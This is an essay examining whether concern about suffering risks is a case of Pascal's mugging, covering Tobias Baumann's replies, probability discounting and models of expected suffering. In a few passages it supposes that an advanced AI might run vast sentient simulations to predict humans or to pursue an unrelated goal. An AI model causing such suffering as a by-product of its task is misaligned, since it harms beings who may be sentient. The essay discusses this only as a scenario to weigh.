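# Are s-risks a case of Pascal's mugging? The objection and Tobias Baumann's reply

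## The objection: tiny probabilities and vast stakes

An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Some researchers think preventing s-risks should be among the first priorities of anyone who wants to do good, because so much is at stake. Others object that these outcomes are so improbable that only their imagined size makes them look important, and that the same reasoning would lead someone to give money to any stranger who promised a large enough reward, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, has argued in reply since 2017 that the probability of s-risks is not negligible.

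### What counts as an s-risk

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about, a scheme summarized in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of some other aim. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, describes an advanced AI that simulates people in great detail in order to predict what humans would do in a conflict. If the simulated people are sentient, they may suffer in vast numbers although nobody wanted them to. An agential s-risk involves someone who inflicts suffering on purpose, such as a malevolent totalitarian dictator. A natural s-risk needs no agent at all: think of the starvation, predation and disease that wild animals endure on Earth, repeated across a great many planets. (The FAQ also mentions people spreading wild-animal suffering to other planets. That case sits awkwardly between types, since nature does the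 harm but settlers carry it.)

The FAQ defines s-risks in two ways. The first definition is events that would bring about suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". *‘S-risks’*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses much the same wording. The second refers to suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means "significant relative to expected future suffering".

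Expected future suffering is the sum, over every way the future might go, of the suffering in that future multiplied by its probability. Applying the relative definition therefore requires estimating how likely the various futures are. On a natural reading, a scenario that adds almost nothing to the sum is not an s-risk, however horrible it would be. Saying that s-risks matter in expectation then mostly restates the definition, and an objector can reply that no scenario meets it. The size definition is better for this dispute because it leaves the probability open for argument.

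### From expected value to the mugger

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, explain that the expected value of any choice is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A one-in-two chance of saving ten lives then counts the same as saving five for certain. This seems harmless when the probabilities and stakes are ordinary. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, gives an extreme example. A 10⁻²⁰ chance (one in a hundred billion billion) of 10⁴⁰ units of value has an expected value of 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁴⁰ = 10²⁰ units. Getting 10²⁰ units for certain has the same expected value, yet few people would be indifferent between the two.

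Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager has the same structure, but with infinite stakes. A believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only something finite if not, so even a minuscule probability of the reward seems to outweigh any worldly cost. Critics often reply that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief. Both choices then offer a chance of infinite reward, so they can no longer be compared in this way.

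Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the listener refuses. In this arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many layers, and the stranger's number has one more arrow. Formal versions of Occam's razor assign lower probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but the few extra symbols needed to write a much larger number lower the probability only modestly while raising the stakes enormously. The threat therefore dominates the expected-value calculation however sceptical the listener is. Yudkowsky was sure that paying would be wrong but admitted that he had no satisfactory account of why.

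*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with manageable numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will use magic tomorrow to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the money in the wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, less the one Pascal gives up. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. If he had named a probability a thousand times lower, the mugger could have promised ten thousand times as many days.

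Some philosophers accept multiplying probabilities by stakes but dispute the probabilities Pascal assigns. One proposal, described on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging*, is to assume that the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so that the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. The same reduction in probability would apply to s-risk work, whose advocates also hope to affect astronomical numbers of beings. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response, modelled on the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. But most of the debate concerns two more drastic options.

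### Paying the mugger or drawing a line

One option is to accept the conclusion. Fanaticism is the view that any probability above zero can outweigh a guaranteed modest good if the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness and also state a version for suffering, in which a reckless person would choose 1,000 years of certain misery over a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period of misery. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) illustrates the problem with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. Heads means happiness on an immense number of planets, and tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. Satan will renew the offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the chance of ever seeing heads is at most one in a googolplex. Pascal, who maximizes expected value, accepts and calls the future "still great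 in expectation".

Beckstead and Thomas use a case they call Devil at Your Deathbed to show why it is hard to avoid favouring tiny chances of vast payoffs. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die shortly afterwards. To avoid this outcome, you must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large improvement because of a minute extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, or deny transitivity, the principle that when one option beats a second and the second beats a third,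 the first also beats the third. They argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three defects: it favours tiny chances of vast payoffs, it is timid, or it denies this principle.

The simplest way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad things can get, but this has an unappealing implication for suffering. Kosonen compares two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. In the second, heads brings far more unhappy lives and tails gives two people lollipops. If badness has a limit and the first gamble's unhappy lives already come close to it, the additional lives in the second add very little badness, and the extra lollipop can make the second gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes.

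The other standard response to the mugger is probability discounting, which means ignoring outcomes below some small probability and calculating as usual with the rest. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The first problem is where to set the threshold, and Kosonen lists several proposals. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks the right figure varies, within reason, from person to person. On Monton's figure, Bostrom's Pascal can dismiss the mugger's offer, but only just. He put the probability that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below the threshold, but the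 probability that the man had any magic powers at 1 in a quadrillion, which is above it.

A worse difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. The *Pascal's mugging* page cites a 1-in-100 risk of catastrophe per century, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A person who discounts the risk minute by minute could ignore it forever. Small probabilities also add up across people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid on course for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, which together would almost certainly succeed. If every operator discounts that tiny chance and saves the small cost of trying, the asteroid hits. Some versions of the discounting rule also imply that a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is worth no more than no ticket.

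Lewis's proposal is more limited than a general rule. On this view, a risk of about one in a million or more should not prompt worries about Pascal's mugging at all, because people routinely guard against such risks and call it prudence. Airliners can fly on one engine if the other stops, and pilots rehearse engine failure in simulators and plan for it again before each take-off. Yet jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours. Lewis treats one in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound on the chance of a failure that ends in a fatal crash, which is low enough for pilots to ignore under Buffon's threshold.

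One in a million is persuasive as a lower threshold, but Lewis doesn't settle which smaller probabilities are Pascalian, meaning that an argument resting on them works only because enormous stakes make up for a minute probability. Lewis regards 10⁻¹⁰ as plausibly Pascalian and leaves open where between that and one in a million the problem begins. Lewis also concedes that the problem of fine description applies here, and loosens the test so that a risk passes if its probability reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable description.

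### The charge against s-risks

Applied to s-risks, the objection runs as follows.

1. The case for making s-risks a priority multiplies the amount of suffering at stake by a probability.
2. That probability is minute.
3. So the case succeeds only because the stakes are enormous enough to make up for it.
4. Nobody should set priorities by an argument of that kind, since whoever did would also have to pay the mugger.
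5. So the case gives no good reason to make s-risks a priority.

A defender willing to be a fanatic can reject premise 4. Baumann rejects premise 2.

Few people seem to have pressed this argument against s-risks in particular. The dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a similar argument against longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. Its mugger takes his figures from the literature on human extinction: a billion people at a time for a billion years, or about ten quadrillion lives. The objection to s-risks appears mainly in the writings of people who reject it. Max Daniel raised it unprompted in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), telling the audience "This is not Pascal's wager!" and admitting that Daniel's own first reaction to such ideas had been "this is absurd". Baumann's FAQ has an entry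 headed "Isn't all that rather far-fetched?", and the Center for Reducing Suffering opens its essay with Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging. None of them names an opponent. A later critic, Rozas, does press the objection, charging the s-risk case with fanaticism.

So the defenders have largely chosen how the objection is worded, and they word it as a claim that the chance of any s-risk ever coming about is tiny. Daniel's imagined sceptic says that we can't even send humans to Mars. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen separates two related arguments against work on extinction. The first is that the risk itself is too small to count, and the second is that the future will probably be too small to matter so much once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. For s-risks, the two arguments are nearly the same, because suffering far beyond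 everything in Earth's history would usually require a population that only such scenarios could provide. Ignoring those scenarios therefore means ignoring most s-risks.

A different complaint is that the probability is made up. Airlines can count engine failures, but nobody has a record of civilizations that did or did not end in astronomical suffering. Suppose the stakes are 10⁴⁰ units. A guess of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an expected value of 10³⁰, and a guess of 10⁻³⁰ gives 10¹⁰. If no evidence favours one guess over the other, we learn nothing from the multiplication. Bostrom's mugger can't make his argument work until he has persuaded Pascal to name a probability. Someone can raise this objection without believing that s-risks are improbable. Premise 2 becomes the claim that no one has grounds for any particular number, which leaves the argument for focusing on s-risks dependent entirely on the size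 of the stakes.

The objection can also apply to an s-risk whose probability is well-founded and not tiny. Someone choosing a career or a charity needs to know the chance that their effort changes whether the outcome occurs, which may be far smaller than the chance of the outcome. Kosonen describes three possible situations: the catastrophe happens whatever you do, it fails to happen whatever you do, or your action decides whether it happens. If the third is improbable enough, a discounter ignores it. Kosonen thinks this is the strongest of the discounting arguments against longtermism, but holds that none of them succeeds. As an invented example, suppose an s-risk has a probability of one in a hundred and a research programme lowers that probability by a millionth of its value. The chance that the programme makes the difference is one in a hundred million, which is a hundredth of Lewis's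 threshold. Showing that the s-risk itself is likely enough to worry about would not change that.

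## 2017: Baumann's argument that the probability is not negligible

Baumann (2017) set out the reply in *S-risks: An introduction*, published on 15 August, and repeated most of it a month later in the FAQ. Baumann concedes that if s-risks had a negligible probability, many people would find it counterintuitive to focus on them merely because the stakes are supposedly astronomical, and adds in a footnote that most people consider Pascalian reasoning dubious. Baumann doesn't dispute these views, but claims that the case for focusing on s-risks doesn't depend on such reasoning, because their probability is "not so negligible after all".

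The same footnote accuses some critics of making a mistake themselves. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes people who dismiss a gamble as another Pascal's wager because its payoff is big. The title refers to the fallacy of seeing the wager, itself considered a fallacy, in every argument with large stakes. Yudkowsky thinks the wager fails because the probability of the reward is tiny and rival possibilities cancel it, and a large payoff is not evidence of either problem. An engineer who gives a dam above a city a one-in-fifty chance of failing is warning of an enormous loss, but nobody would call the warning Pascalian. However, a commenter in a later discussion of Yudkowsky's point gives a reason for caution. When the stakes are finite, the argument succeeds only if the probability is high enough, so an inflated probability can mislead people just as an enormous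 promise can.

Baumann's stakes are also smaller than the mugger's. In two more footnotes, he says that the far future is probably not many orders of magnitude more important than the present, and that s-risks need not be many orders of magnitude larger than today's suffering. This fits poorly with the word "astronomical", but it makes the argument less Pascalian. Suppose, for illustration, that an s-risk would involve a thousand times as much suffering as the world contains now. At a probability of one in a hundred, the expected suffering is ten times today's. At one in a million, it is a thousandth of today's, so with stakes of this size Baumann's argument fails unless the probability is well above that.

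### Many separate ways to go wrong

Baumann calls s-risks disjunctive, meaning that they could come about in several unrelated ways. So even if every scenario anyone can describe is highly unlikely, the chance that some s-risk occurs may not be negligible. *Non-Negligible*, an unsigned essay that the Center for Reducing Suffering posted around the turn of 2026, gives an example. If scientists learned that digital minds are impossible, this would do little to reduce the risks from industrialized animal farming or authoritarian control.

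How much this argument raises the probability of an s-risk depends on how likely each pathway is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten independent pathways, each with a 1% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one. If each chance is one in a million, the total is about one in 100,000. The total can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so with ten pathways it is at most ten times the probability of the most likely one. At 10⁻¹⁰ each, it would take ten thousand pathways to reach the one-in-a-million level at which Lewis stops worrying about Pascal's mugging.

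So the argument works well against someone who dismisses s-risks one scenario at a time, much as the discounter ignores a risk minute by minute. It is much weaker against someone who thinks every pathway is extremely improbable.

The pathways may also depend on one another. Suppose all ten require an enormous population, which has a 20% chance of ever existing, and each pathway has a 1% chance once that population exists. The total falls from 9.6% to about 1.9%. (If the original 1% figures already allowed for the population, each pathway has a 5% chance once the population exists, and the total falls only to 8.0%.) The Center for Reducing Suffering calls the pathways independent, but later argues in the same essay that technology and population growth, which are shared conditions, would make s-risks of every kind more likely or larger. A shared condition with a 20% chance lowers the total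 to a limited extent, but if all the pathways required a condition with a one-in-a-billion chance, the total could be no higher than one in a billion, however many pathways were added.

Artificial sentience, at least, is not required for every pathway to an s-risk. Baumann points out in the FAQ that people could spread wild-animal suffering to other planets without AI.

Baumann also counts scenarios that nobody has thought of. Medieval knights could not have conceived of the atomic bomb, and Baumann thinks it plausible that such "black swans", or unforeseen events, make up a significant fraction of s-risks. It is reasonable to expect surprises from future technology, which is a good reason not to treat a list of known scenarios as complete. But black swans are a poor basis for any particular total probability, because nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario nobody has described,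 and the future may also hold unforeseen ways of preventing suffering.

Adding scenarios to a list invites the objection that anyone can think up more claims with high stakes and low probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes this point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* and calls the practice the naming game. The many-gods reply to Pascal's wager is a familiar example. Someone could also counter a hopeful forecast by naming the "time of Carol", in which a dictator of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. Thorstad is criticizing longtermists and never mentions s-risks, but the time of Carol would be one. He thinks the right response is to show that this scenario is implausible, rather than to invent a benevolent Darryl to balance it.

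Thorstad adds that most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because competing claims can't all be true. This is correct for detailed scenarios, but s-risks are a broad class of scenarios. A shuffled deck of cards can come out in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so any particular order is extremely improbable, yet the top card is a spade one time in four. A broad class can also be improbable. Counting the scenarios in it doesn't settle whether it is, so we need evidence about how the future is likely to go.

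Evidence also affects whether the scenarios cancel out. Hiller and Hasan allow someone to discount a tiny chance of a great reward if the alternative carries many symmetric but less salient chances. In the talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel denies that s-risks are symmetric in this way. Pascal relied on one arbitrarily selected collection of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than another. Concern about s-risks, Daniel says, draws on scientific theories and a great deal of knowledge about how the world works. Daniel concludes only that such reasoning "could in principle justify" the view that the probability is not negligible, so the justification itself still has to be given.

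### Progress, power and indifference

Baumann argues that the probability of s-risks is not negligible because the assumptions behind them are all plausible. In his view, barring a global upheaval, technological progress will probably continue, and space settlement will become feasible at some point. He also expects advanced technology to make it easier to create unprecedented amounts of suffering, whether or not anyone intends it. He calls it "at least possible" that the powerful will care too little about what weaker beings go through.

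Baumann qualifies nearly all of this in footnotes. Space settlement may be feasible but not widely wanted. The Global Priorities Project had put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization at 19%, which Baumann thinks is too high but doesn't rule out. Better technology also makes it easier to prevent suffering, so greater power doesn't show that s-risks are likely unless there is also a motive to cause suffering or a lack of concern about it. The argument therefore depends heavily on indifference, which is the assumption Baumann states most weakly.

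These assumptions must also all hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each of the three has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%. At 10% each, it is 0.1%. Adding pathways raises the total probability, but each pathway requires several things to happen.

Artificial sentience shows how many conditions such a conjunction can include. Baumann expects artificial minds to have economically useful advantages over biological ones, so people might create them in large numbers. We have no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very different from brains, and philosophers and scientists failed to recognize it in animals for thousands of years. If large numbers of these workers were sentient and people had little concern for them, their situation would closely resemble factory farming. For this to produce an s-risk, artificial minds must be capable of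 suffering, people must build the kind that suffers, the numbers must be vast, and people must fail to fix the problem in time.

In the FAQ, Baumann gives reasons to think artificial sentience is possible. He imagines replacing the neurons of a living brain one at a time with chips that do the same job, and asks at what point, if at all, the brain would stop being sentient. He also cites several theories of consciousness on which artificial sentience is possible in principle, including integrated information theory. That theory gives his case only limited support, since its leading proponents deny that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, though differently built machines might be. Baumann then says that certainty isn't necessary for moral concern and that it is "sufficient that we can't rule it out". This may be a good rule for how to treat a machine that might be suffering, but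 it doesn't show that the probability isn't tiny, because Pascal can't rule out the mugger's magic powers either.

Baumann's argument resembles what Thorstad calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic argues that a bold claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, the defender offers no substantial new evidence but replies that the claim deserves at least a nontrivial probability, which is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad's example is the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low for a very long time. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered Thorstad's doubts about this hypothesis by arguing that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

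Thorstad thinks a claim like the time of perils hypothesis has a trivial probability by default, and that it takes argument to raise it. Ambitious versions of the hypothesis combine claims about how high the risk is today, how quickly and how far it will fall, and how long it will stay down. Thorstad does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. Chappell replied in the comments that the percentages were only illustrative and that the point was about how expected value works. A high-stakes hypothesis can't be ignored just because the case for it is inconclusive. Chappell also called dystopias like Thorstad's far less credible than the time of perils, so a defender of s-risks can't count on Chappell's support.

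The two sides disagree about the burden of proof. Baumann says in the FAQ that anyone who dismisses s-risks must be highly confident that their probability is negligible, and that this confidence is hard to justify on reflection. If Thorstad is right about the default, that confidence is easy to justify for any bold claim made without evidence. By that standard, it isn't enough to argue that s-risks can't be ruled out. Baumann's case survives to the extent that he gives reasons, and he does for continued progress and growing power, which both have a long history.

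Thorstad also warns that defenders can't use the gambit many times, because each use lowers the probability by orders of magnitude. A 10% probability is not negligible on its own, but six steps at 10% each multiply to one in a million, which is Lewis's threshold. Defenders of s-risks should therefore be wary of scenarios with many steps and prefer those in which most steps are probable.

Evidence that people neglect the powerless has no bearing on the other doubt Kosonen described, that the future will be too small for the stakes to be so vast. In the debate about extinction, defenders who stress how likely a catastrophe is can strengthen this doubt, because a civilization in great danger is less likely to last long enough to become enormous.

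The *Non-Negligible* essay illustrates how much the argument depends on population size. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that in a vast population, a disaster could cause astronomical suffering even if it affected only a tiny fraction. In a hypothetical population of 10²⁰ beings, a failure that harmed one in a million would harm 100 trillion. If such a population is at all likely, an s-risk could occur without the whole future going badly. The argument is much weaker if a population that large is not a realistic prospect.

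Baumann's 2017 answer is that technology will probably make space settlement feasible. In 2020 he added that even a future confined to Earth could hold vast numbers of sentient beings. Whether that is enough depends on how much suffering counts as an s-risk. Baumann introduces s-risks as suffering far beyond "anything we've done so far", so his baseline is the suffering humans have caused. The FAQ's baseline is all suffering on Earth to date, which includes hundreds of millions of years of animals starving, falling ill and eating one another. Some future industry on Earth might cause many times more suffering than humans have so far. To exceed all suffering on Earth to date, it would probably need immense numbers of artificial minds, and the doubts about artificial sentience would apply here too.

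### Factory farming as a precedent

Factory farming is the best evidence that indifference can cause suffering, and Baumann describes it as the product of economic incentives and technical feasibility. Most people don't approve of animal suffering for its own sake. They want tasty food, and the cheapest way to supply it happens to involve suffering. An incidental s-risk would have the same structure on a larger scale, so factory farming shows that one can happen without anyone having unusual motives.

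*Non-Negligible* extends this argument to the other kinds of s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that tyrants and terrorists inflict suffering deliberately, that factory farming and the collateral brutality of war cause it as a by-product, and that predation and disease cause it without any agent. On this account, only the scale of s-risks would be new. This is the essay's most useful addition to the 2017 case because the mechanisms are already documented, which leaves only the scale in doubt.

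But the historical evidence is mixed. Baumann considers the possibility that technological progress has reduced animal suffering overall, because expanding civilization destroyed the habitats of wild animals. He replies that this effect was purely incidental and so is weak evidence about future technology. The suffering on factory farms is incidental too, so it isn't clear why an accidental increase should be much stronger evidence than an accidental reduction. A better answer would be that the increase came from a lasting tendency to choose cheap methods without considering the harm to animals, and that this tendency could carry over to new technology. Baumann also mentions that cultured meat might make conventional animal farming obsolete, in which case the precedent would partly be one of technology ending a moral catastrophe.

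That possibility supports a more general optimism. Future people will want good outcomes and work towards them, whereas a very bad outcome seems to require things to go wrong in quite specific ways. Very good futures therefore look much more likely than very bad ones.

Baumann answers a version of this in the FAQ, where the argument is that people are at least somewhat benevolent and that technology will make it easier to be kind. He accepts that this has some merit, but replies that people tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution whether or not it causes suffering, and that the argument doesn't cover suffering from escalating conflict or malice. He adds that a larger population could contain more total suffering even if happiness grew faster.

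In his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel addresses the claim that such a specific outcome would happen only if someone intended it. He agrees that people are very unlikely to create large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose. But the first sentient AIs might be unable to communicate in written language, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. An AI with an unrelated goal might run sentient simulations to gather information. Rivals in a conflict might cause suffering to coerce each other, even though they all dislike it.

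These replies show that an s-risk can arise without anyone malicious. They don't show that bad futures are as likely as good ones, but the dispute over Pascal's mugging doesn't require that. Even if good futures were a thousand times more likely than bad ones, the probability of a bad one would still be far above one in a million. To dismiss s-risks as negligible, an optimist has to make the much stronger claim that benevolence will almost never fail in any of the relevant ways.

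The FAQ also gives a weaker answer. If the future will be good automatically, someone trying to reduce suffering has little left to do, so it makes sense to concentrate on the possibility that it won't be. This is sensible advice if there is a real chance that it won't be. Otherwise, anyone who follows it is planning for whichever world makes their efforts matter most, just as the mugger's victim does.

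Neither of Baumann's 2017 texts gives a number; his 2022 book uses a figure of one in a thousand. Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. 80,000 Hours disagrees, at least about outcomes worse than extinction. It guesses that these are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, but says there is too little research to know. It also thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if there are many more individuals. Under the FAQ's size definition, that would be an s-risk even if most of those individuals were happy, so part of the disagreement is about which outcomes count as s-risks.

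The Center for Reducing Suffering now lists as an open question whether some of the more speculative s-risk scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging. The question appears in *Facing Up to the Worst*, its invitation to apply for a fellowship starting in early 2026. The invitation says that fellows may legitimately conclude that s-risks are too unlikely to be a top priority, provided they first examine the different ways in which one could happen.

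## 2020 and 2021: how much expected suffering lies in the worst futures

In 2017 Baumann multiplied the scope of s-risks by their probability and concluded that they "plausibly outweigh present-day suffering in expectation". But someone who wants to reduce future suffering could also work on the more ordinary suffering that the future will probably contain. If most expected future suffering is of this ordinary kind, s-risks could be too likely to ignore and still not deserve priority. If nearly all of it lies in a few extremely improbable futures, the Pascal's mugging objection applies again.

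### Three possible futures

In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) breaks the case for prioritizing s-risks into three premises: longtermism, a priority on reducing suffering, and what he calls worst-case focus. The last is the claim that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce expected future suffering.

Baumann explains worst-case focus with a model of three futures. In one, better technology and moral standards have ended severe suffering. In an ordinary future, there is about as much suffering as now, because factory farms or something like them still exist and wild animals still get little help. In an astronomical future, an s-risk has occurred. Someone who accepts worst-case focus thinks the astronomical future is so much worse than the ordinary one that preventing it matters most, even though it is less likely.

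The less likely an astronomical future is, the more suffering it must contain to add more to expected suffering than the ordinary future does. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary future has a 50% chance and contains one unit of suffering, so it adds half a unit to expected suffering. An astronomical future with a 1% chance adds more than that if it contains over 50 units. At one in a million, it must contain over 500,000 units, and at one in ten billion, over five billion.

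Baumann thinks a future moral catastrophe would very likely exceed anything so far by many orders of magnitude, and that it is hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to offset this difference in scale. In 2017 he had said only that s-risks need not be many orders of magnitude larger than today's suffering. Larger stakes let the argument hold at lower probabilities, but also make it look more like the mugger's argument.

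Comparing equal shifts in probability in this model can be misleading. Moving one percentage point of probability from the astronomical future to the ordinary one would prevent far more suffering than moving one point from the ordinary future to the one without severe suffering. But if the astronomical future has a probability of one in a million, that risk can be reduced by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

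The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds a reason to expect little from work on ordinary futures. If no s-risk occurs, people may end most of the severe suffering anyway by curing diseases and replacing animal farming, although the guide leaves open whether they would help wild animals. It also acknowledges that focusing on the worst cases assumes they are likely enough to matter.

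### The extreme outcome dominance hypothesis

Baumann studies a fuller range of futures in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* The copy on his website is dated February 2021, but his October 2020 article already refers to this analysis, so he had probably posted the paper by then. He wants to know how far to accept "Pascalian" wagers about terrible futures, and whether to study specific disasters or look for strategies that help in many scenarios.

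The extreme outcome dominance hypothesis (EODH) is the claim that a small share of the worst futures contains most expected suffering. Expected suffering is the sum of each possible future's suffering multiplied by its probability. Baumann writes S₀.₀₁/S₁ for the fraction of this sum that comes from the worst 1% of futures, measured by probability. One version of EODH is that this fraction is more than 0.5, and another is that the worst 5% of futures contain more than 80% of expected suffering.

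He also suggests applying the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to suffering across possible futures. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it. EODH then requires a coefficient of, say, at least 0.75. The coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

Baumann finds it plausible that the amount of future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful actors cooperate and what values they hold. Multiplying many such factors produces roughly a lognormal distribution, in which most futures are fairly mild and a few are far worse. Suppose each of ten factors has an even chance of doubling the suffering or halving it. In about 1.1% of futures, at least nine factors double it, and these futures contain about 38% of expected suffering. If each factor instead triples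 the suffering or cuts it to a third, the same 1.1% of futures contain about 74%.

The spread of a lognormal distribution depends on a number called σ (sigma). At σ = 1, a future on the edge of the worst 1% contains about ten times as much suffering as the median future. At σ = 2 it contains about 105 times as much, and at σ = 3 about 1,070 times. Baumann gives Gini coefficients of 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.84 for σ = 2. The other figures below come from standard formulas, not from Baumann. He also considers a Pareto distribution, shown in the last row, which has a heavier tail. The closer its index is to 1, the more of the expected suffering lies in the worst futures.

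| Distribution of suffering | Gini coefficient | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | under 0.01% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 4% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 28% |

For a lognormal distribution, the share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This share exceeds one half only when σ is above about 2.33. Baumann's definitions can therefore give different results. At σ = 2, EODH is true by the Gini test but false by the 1% test.

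The last column matters most for Pascal's mugging. A one-in-a-hundred chance is far too large to be Pascalian, so EODH could be true without relying on tiny probabilities. At σ = 3, someone who ignored the worst one in a million futures would leave out only 4% of expected suffering. With the Pareto distribution they would leave out 28%, although its Gini coefficient is almost the same as that of the lognormal with σ = 2.

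Baumann doesn't estimate σ, but he doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between possible states of the world. A range of six orders of magnitude would still put much of the expected suffering in the worst 1% of states. If that range covers the middle 98% of a lognormal distribution, σ is about 3 and the worst 1% contain about 74% of expected suffering. If it covers the middle 99.8%, σ is about 2.2 and the share is about 46%.

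The product model also conflicts somewhat with the 2017 argument that s-risks are disjunctive. When factors multiply, one very favourable factor can prevent most of the suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same structure to argue that excellent futures are rare, since one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise good one. In its example, the value of the future is the product of five random numbers between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. But if s-risks have several separate pathways, a factor that blocks one may leave the others open. A better model would multiply the factors within each pathway and then add the results.

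Baumann mentions in passing that some distributions have no finite expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the total value of the future. One example is a symmetrical curve with tails so heavy that it has no average. If suffering had no finite expected value, the share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures would be undefined. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory could still compare our options.

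### What Baumann averages away

Baumann mostly applies EODH to states that civilization might settle into, rather than to final outcomes. Final outcomes could be very unequal simply because we don't know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. He therefore assigns each state the amount of suffering we would expect from it, given our present uncertainty.

This makes sense for someone deciding which kind of civilization to promote, but it can hide the tiny probabilities that the objection is about. Suppose every state carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units of suffering and otherwise leads to one unit. Every state then has the same expected suffering, about 1,001 units, even though about 99.9% of it comes from the one-in-a-billion outcome. Baumann grants that extreme cases are more likely to dominate among final outcomes, so his more moderate result does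 not rule out a Pascalian case for s-risks.

### Wars, disasters and crimes

There is no data on future suffering, so Baumann asks whether the worst cases account for most of the harm from other bad things. The strongest evidence that they do comes from war. He cites *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), which covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The distribution had such a heavy tail that its average at first looked infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. After allowing for that limit, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. A record without the largest possible disasters can therefore understate the expected harm.

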